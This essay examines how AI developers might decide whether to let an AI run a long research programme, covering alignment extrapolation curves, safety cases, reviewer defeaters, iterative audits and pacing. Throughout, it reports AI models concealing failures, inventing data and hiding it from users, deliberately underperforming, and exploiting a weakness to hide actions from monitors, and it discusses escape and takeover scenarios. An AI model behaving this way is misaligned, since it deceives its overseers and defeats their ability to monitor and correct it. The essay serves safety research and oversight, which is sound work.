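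A theorem like this applies to systems that nobody has built yet, but it does not identify the quantity a system will maximise. An AI that maximised the number of instructions it followed would be as consistent as one that maximised paperclips. The theorem gives reason for concern only with the added premise that most quantities are dangerous to maximise and that training will not find a safe one. Turner's result about gathering resources needs the same premise.

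Real systems may also be too inconsistent for the theorem to apply. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors that go in the same direction each time (bias) from errors that differ each time (variance). A system that pursues the wrong goal will tend to show bias, while a muddled one will show variance. In an artificial task where models learned to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a function, larger models had much less bias, but their variance fell less, especially over long sequences. If the company's AI develops in the same way, a failure in month five is more likely to be a blunder than part of a plan. But an artificial task is weak evidence for this, and blunders can also do irreversible harm.

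Belrose and Pope go further and question whether a goal inside an AI would control its behaviour in the way people fear. They imagine a hospital system that has a language model propose plans for an operation, scores each plan for the risk of a lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If the system searched through far more plans, they would expect it to pick something absurd that happens to score well, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital. Their prediction is plausible for a scorer that learned only from old medical records, but it is less clear that it applies to an AI that understands what it is trying to achieve and has learned to carry out long projects.

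*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of offering no theory that data could refute. The criticism is fair in that good behaviour by today's models is compatible with their prediction, which concerns systems more powerful than people. But the optimistic prediction also assumes that habits learned from human text and ordinary rewards will survive in such systems, which nobody has tested. Neither side can claim that its view is the default, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no prediction is favoured over any other without assumptions.

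### Measuring how behaviour generalises

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt proposes measuring how alignment carries over within the test domain and extrapolating from there. The ideal graph would show how well an AI behaves on tasks of a given length and difficulty, depending on how long its training tasks were and how well people supervised them. Developers could vary the AI's abilities at the same time.

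Judging an AI's answers on tasks that are hard to check still requires someone who knows what a good answer looks like. Greenblatt suggests using unpublished conceptual research, such as work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Developers could see whether an AI reproduces or improves on findings it could not have read in training.

Here is an invented example of such a curve. The company trains a version of its AI with checkers who can assess only tasks that would take a person an hour. It then sets longer tasks, has experts go through the results thoroughly, and records how often the AI concealed a failure. It has measurements for tasks of up to 64 hours:

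| Length of task in hours of human work | Concealment if the trend continues | Concealment if the trend breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (measured) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 (measured) | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 16 (measured) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 64 (measured) | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,024 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 4,096 | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| 16,384 | 5.7% | 25% |

Each time task length quadruples, concealment rises by a factor of about 1.4. If this continues, a programme equivalent to 16,384 hours of one person's work (about eight years) has a 5.7 per cent chance of including a concealed failure. In the last column, the factor rises to 3 beyond 1,024 hours, perhaps because only the longest projects produce failures that nobody could discover. The chance is then 25 per cent, although the four measurements are the same in both cases.

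Small errors in the slope matter too. If the true factor were 1.6 throughout the extrapolation, the final figure would be about 9 per cent.

Greenblatt's trial run, a fifth as long as the programme, would extend past the point where the trend breaks. But at that length, the two columns imply concealment rates of about 4 and 7 per cent, and the company would need a few hundred trials to tell these apart, with experts to check each one. Greenblatt considers this checking a bigger problem than the programme's length.

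The curve is more useful for choosing between training methods. Suppose the company trains a second version with checkers who can assess 16-hour tasks. If this version conceals failures on 1.3 per cent of the 64-hour tasks, compared with 1.4 per cent for the first, honesty hardly depends on how well people can check the work. If the rate falls to 0.2 per cent, honesty depends heavily on checking, which is a problem because nobody can check the whole programme. Greenblatt wants methods that make behaviour depend little on the quality of supervision, so that the exact shape of the curve matters less.

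This comparison can expose an AI that has learned habits that please its checkers, because weaker checkers should make those habits worse. It would not expose an AI that works out what the best available tests could detect and behaves well on all of them, since such an AI could produce a flat curve. Greenblatt would treat this case much like scheming, by trying to read the AI's reasoning or by deceiving it about which tests are possible.

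Theories of generalisation could help the company decide where to look for a break. If a theory implies that the AI will behave differently once its work is too long for anyone to review, the company can create that condition early by giving the AI a 16-hour task and convincing it that nobody will read the result. The company can also practise extrapolating. From the first three measurements in the table, it would have predicted 1.4 per cent for 64-hour tasks. If it had found 5 per cent instead, it would have discovered a break while it could still recover. A correct prediction is much better evidence for the next step, to 256 hours, than for the four steps to the full programme.

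## How do developers decide when neither tests nor arguments are conclusive?

Before it hands over its research, the company might have 3,000 clean tasks, a proof about its logging program, a probe that works on known lies and a curve that stops at 64 hours. None of these is enough to decide whether to go ahead, so somebody has to weigh them together. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a *safety case*, the kind of structured argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched for an AI trained by debate. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in a standard graphical notation.

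### A safety case for the research programme

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the AI's reports agree with the log". *Evidence* establishes a relevant fact, such as the result of 3,000 tasks. An *argument* is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim. Bridging premises belong to the argument, which writers can easily leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence is enough.

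The company's main claim might be that its six-month programme will not lead it to build a successor that people cannot control. It could argue that this would happen only if one of five smaller claims were false:

| Claim | Evidence | Bridging premise | Is the premise tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The log contains every experiment | A proof, and skilled attackers who failed to bypass the program | The AI has no other way to run experiments | Partly |
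| The AI's reports agree with the log | 3,000 clean week-long tasks | Honesty does not depend on the length of the task | **Untested** beyond a week |
| Monitors would notice a long plan to steer the research | The AI fails long tasks when it cannot write | The AI tried its best on those tasks, and such a plan needs as much reasoning | **Untested** |
| Experts would reject unsound research | They found most of the errors that colleagues planted in old projects | Real errors are as easy to recognise as planted ones | **Untested** |
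| The company would stop in time | Staff halted a training run quickly in a drill | A warning comes before the irreversible step, and managers act on it | **Untested** |

The argument depends on a sixth premise, that these five claims cover every way the programme could go wrong. This premise is also untested, and no experiment could show that the list is complete.

Suppose the six premises are independent and the company gives each a 95 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. If a false premise leaves the company with the 20 per cent risk it would have estimated without the argument, the overall risk is at least 0.26 × 20 per cent, or about 5 per cent. Making the premise about the log certain would lower this only to about 4.5 per cent. The company could reduce the risk more by working on several of the other premises, which it might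 not have noticed without writing them down.

Lee and colleagues also classify the reasoning in safety cases as deductive, inductive, statistical, analogical or *abductive* (inferring the best explanation). The proof about the logging program is deductive, so a reviewer would question its assumptions. The 3,000 tasks provide statistical support, so a reviewer would ask how the company chose them. The inference "The AI wrote down no plan, so it had none" is abductive, so a reviewer would look for another explanation, such as a plan simple enough to carry out without writing. The labels help reviewers find the right objection, but they don't measure an argument's strength.

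Because nobody can say what the right output would have been, AI developers often argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues point out that many of those people and programs were never formally certified as safe either. But this comparison can miss errors that copies of an AI share. Human researchers also leave out failed experiments, but they do not all leave out the same one, as thousands of copies of a single AI might.

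### How a reviewer attacks it

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a step in the argument a *defeater*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists questions reviewers can use to find defeaters, several of which are difficult for the company to answer.

Reviewers should ask whether evidence for one part of the case weakens another. If the AI does excellent research, the experts will find less to reject, but an AI that good may also be able to plan more without writing, which undermines the claim about monitors. Reviewers should also check that words keep the same meaning throughout the case. A "failed experiment" in the log may be one that crashed, while the failure that matters most may be an experiment that ran perfectly and showed that the successor's design was flawed. Finally, they should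 ask whether the case holds together only because it draws the boundary of the system too narrowly. The company's table, for example, omits thieves who might copy the AI.

Barrett and colleagues use the term *pathological coherence* for a safety case that looks consistent because its writers left out awkward facts or smoothed over disagreement. Feakins and colleagues quote a similar objection from Greenblatt, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to believe it, and they may convince themselves before anyone else if they also want to launch the product.

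A finished safety case is evidence of safety only to the extent that the company would have failed to write one for an unsafe AI. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its AI is unsafe. If its staff would write a convincing case for 95 per cent of safe AIs and 80 per cent of unsafe ones, a convincing case lowers that chance from 20 per cent to about 17 per cent. If independent reviewers would approve 80 per cent of safe AIs and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, their approval lowers it from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. The reviewers' ability to reject bad cases therefore matters more than how persuasive the document is.

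OpenAI has started to let outsiders do some of this reviewing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that it signed with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers:

- Training did not give models an incentive to do so.
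- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims rest on not finding something, so their strength depends partly on the fourth. The fourth needs the most scrutiny because OpenAI's own measurements suggest that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

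### What older industries do differently

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the practice behind it. Researchers tend to write the case when a model is finished, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

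In the older practice, engineers first list *hazards*, the possible sources of harm. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and keep a record until the system is retired. A named person then has to accept the *residual risk* or pay for further work. A safety case that does not grow out of this process becomes what critics call "paper safety", a document that merely formalizes a decision already made. The company would therefore have to ask before training whether its rewards could teach the AI to hide failures, because the AI may already have learned to hide them by the time the company has 3,000 clean tasks.

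This advice is sensible even if the analogy with aircraft fails, because it gives the company reasons for trust that do not come from the final tests. The rest of the practice may not carry over. British engineers reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, and suggest that this principle makes the difficulty manageable. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is out of proportion to it, and a company following the principle could never stop spending and start the programme.

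Austin Long, a doctoral student in York's safety-assurance community, makes a more basic objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). Long argues that anyone who applies these methods to a highly capable AI immediately meets the unsolved scientific problems that researchers in agent foundations study. For example, engineers first have to draw a boundary between the system and its environment and state the conditions in which they will use the system. But the company's AI is supposed to help build a successor. The company must either treat the successor as part of the system and show that something nobody has designed is safe, or treat it as part of the environment and leave the main danger out of the safety case.

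### Does the person who decides understand the case?

A long safety case used to show at least that somebody had understood the system well enough to write it. Barrett and colleagues worry that this is no longer true, because AI can produce a coherent document that nobody understands, and companies leave little time for scrutiny. They want the person who makes the decision to demonstrate an understanding of the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering at all. (The company might otherwise examine "hand over all the research or none" in great detail without asking about handing over a tenth.)

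Proposed practical tests might ask the decision-maker to defend the case without help from an AI, find the flaw in a plausible argument that an AI wrote, or predict how the case would change if one piece of evidence turned out to be weak. For instance, the manager of the company's programme should be able to say which claims would still hold if the AI had underperformed on purpose when it could not write.

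Nobody can understand every detail, so decision-makers may rely on other people if they can explain why those people deserve trust. Decision-makers also list what they do not understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. Not knowing how a test works internally may be harmless if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on something they do not understand, they have to learn it, justify relying on someone else, or not go ahead.

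Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted an AI to write its code, and on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They report that the exercise changed the system, the decision and the safety argument. But they have designed the tests of understanding without giving them to a real decision-maker, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions.

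### Safety cases for training

In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform on tests and undermine monitoring. Two years later, developers had to deal with real models that misbehaved during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

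The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some of the guidelines. Developers should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, block runs that exceed set limits on evaluation awareness, and use monitors that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines do not cover deployment. Mowshowitz adds in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that they include written dissents, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Written dissents partly answer the worry about motivated reasoning, because they require someone to imagine how the run could go wrong.

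Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

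In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, opposes using safety cases to set the pace of AI development. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and dangerous development would continue with their endorsement.

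Westover also objects to waiting until a model is dangerous before stopping it, because efforts to stop it may take effect more slowly than expected. Thieves could also steal a company's methods long before it deploys anything. Requiring a case before training, as OpenAI proposes, would help with the timing but would not supply a sound argument. Westover would prefer regulation that slows AI research immediately while people develop a science of risk assessment. For example, it could bar developers from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

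### Making the step smaller

If nobody can write a convincing argument for a large step, developers can try to take a smaller one. Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes auditing a model at several points during training, using many different methods. If an audit revealed signs of misalignment, developers would look for a rough cause, return to an earlier version of the model and train it again. Monitoring after release would give them further chances to catch problems. Under this approach, developers would largely give up on confident, principled arguments that a model will be safe, and hope instead to find and correct mistakes.

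This approach has a big advantage over a safety case, because developers whose theory of training is wrong may only have to try again. The individual audits can also be mediocre. If four methods each detect 70 per cent of misaligned models and fail independently, only 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent, of such models would pass all four.

But retraining until a model passes the audits also selects for bad models that the audits miss. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a good model, 45 per cent produce a bad one that the audits catch, and 5 per cent produce a bad one that they miss. If the company retrains until a model passes, the chance that the model is bad is 5/55, or about 9 per cent. That is much lower than the 50 per cent chance without audits, but more attempts of the same kind will not reduce it. The company would need better audits, or would have to learn enough from its failures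 to produce fewer bad models that the audits miss.

*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026) recommends smaller steps, because they need weaker bridging premises. Going straight from week-long tasks to a 26-week programme multiplies the length by 26. Greenblatt's trial run at a fifth of the intended length would take about five weeks, splitting the increase into two jumps of roughly five times each. If the company doubled the length each time instead, it would run trials of 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks. A problem that appears only after ten weeks would show up in the 16-week trial, but a five-week trial would miss it.

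Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale. It wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding.

Supporters of this approach still need an argument for why a successful trial makes the next one safe enough. They do not require it to be conclusive, because they expect to correct it from experience. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether failures will be visible, whether developers can keep the steps small while competing, and whether they can avoid eventually taking a step they cannot test.

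### Will the failures be visible?

Both sides can cite OpenAI's experience. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that some staff used internally. The model failed in ways that the tests before its release had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored access for a limited group. This process is how small steps are supposed to work. Tests also found that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. Business Today reports that when a model in training reached the internet in September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it.

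But models also hide their failures. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. OpenAI caught it, but the six cases do not show how often models do such things or how many cases OpenAI missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

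The company could estimate how many violations it misses by comparing two different checks. Suppose one check finds 40 violations in a trial, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first check found 24 of the second's 30, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all violations, there were 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 between them, so both checks missed about four. This method assumes that a violation one check misses is no harder for the other to find. An AI that knew how to avoid both checks could commit any number of violations without changing the estimate.

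The record therefore supports modest optimism about current models. Many of their failures become visible, and some appear only in real use, which is a good reason to run limited trials. The record is much weaker evidence about a more capable model that tries to hide its failures.

### Can the steps stay small?

Small steps take time. The four doubling trials would last 30 weeks in total, longer than the programme itself, not counting the time experts would need to check the results. A single five-week trial would be quicker but would reveal less.

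In 2026 developers showed that they can delay work for weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and paused its most capable models again in September until 1 October. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any safety incident. Precautions can also require more computing power. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

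Each of these delays was shorter than the company's series of trials. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared capability limits that companies could cross only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This would make it easier to take small steps, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's preferred measure of ability, how well a model predicts text, is also hard to compare between companies.

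The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge during development. A step that looks small to a developer, such as one more training run, may therefore greatly increase a system's abilities.

Waiting can also be dangerous, as Westover acknowledges, if a hostile rival builds powerful AI first. Suppose the company puts the risk of starting now at 5 per cent. The trials would lower this to 3 per cent but add a 1 per cent chance of a disaster caused by someone less careful. The total would be 4 per cent, so the company should run the trials. If the added risk were 3 per cent, the total would be 6 per cent and it should start now. The company would be guessing at all of these numbers, and it has a commercial reason to overestimate the risk from its rivals.

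### The step that remains

Dividing a risk into smaller steps does not reduce it if every step is irreversible. If each of five such steps has a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the combined risk is almost 10 per cent. Smaller steps make the company safer only if it can survive a failure and learn from it.

Keeping failures survivable is difficult. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These measures make further trials safer, but the break-in shows that developers can be wrong about which experiments they can recover from.

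The company could lengthen its trials, give the AI more freedom and have it train small successors inside a sealed data centre, but eventually it would have to let the AI help train a dangerous successor. Carlsmith hopes that the rest of the world could stop an AI even then, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect that nobody could. The trials so far cannot settle this disagreement, because they all involved systems that people could still stop.

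The company could at least narrow its last argument by running a 16-week trial. If the trial was clean, the company would have to argue that an AI that was honest for 16 weeks will stay honest for another ten, and that it will do so when it can influence a successor powerful enough to matter, rather than that honesty on week-long tasks lasts for six months. The first claim is close to what the company would have observed, but the second belongs in Barrett and colleagues' register as something the decision-maker does not understand and on which the decision depends. Under their rule, the company would not go ahead, because no trial can settle the second claim and no one else understands it either.
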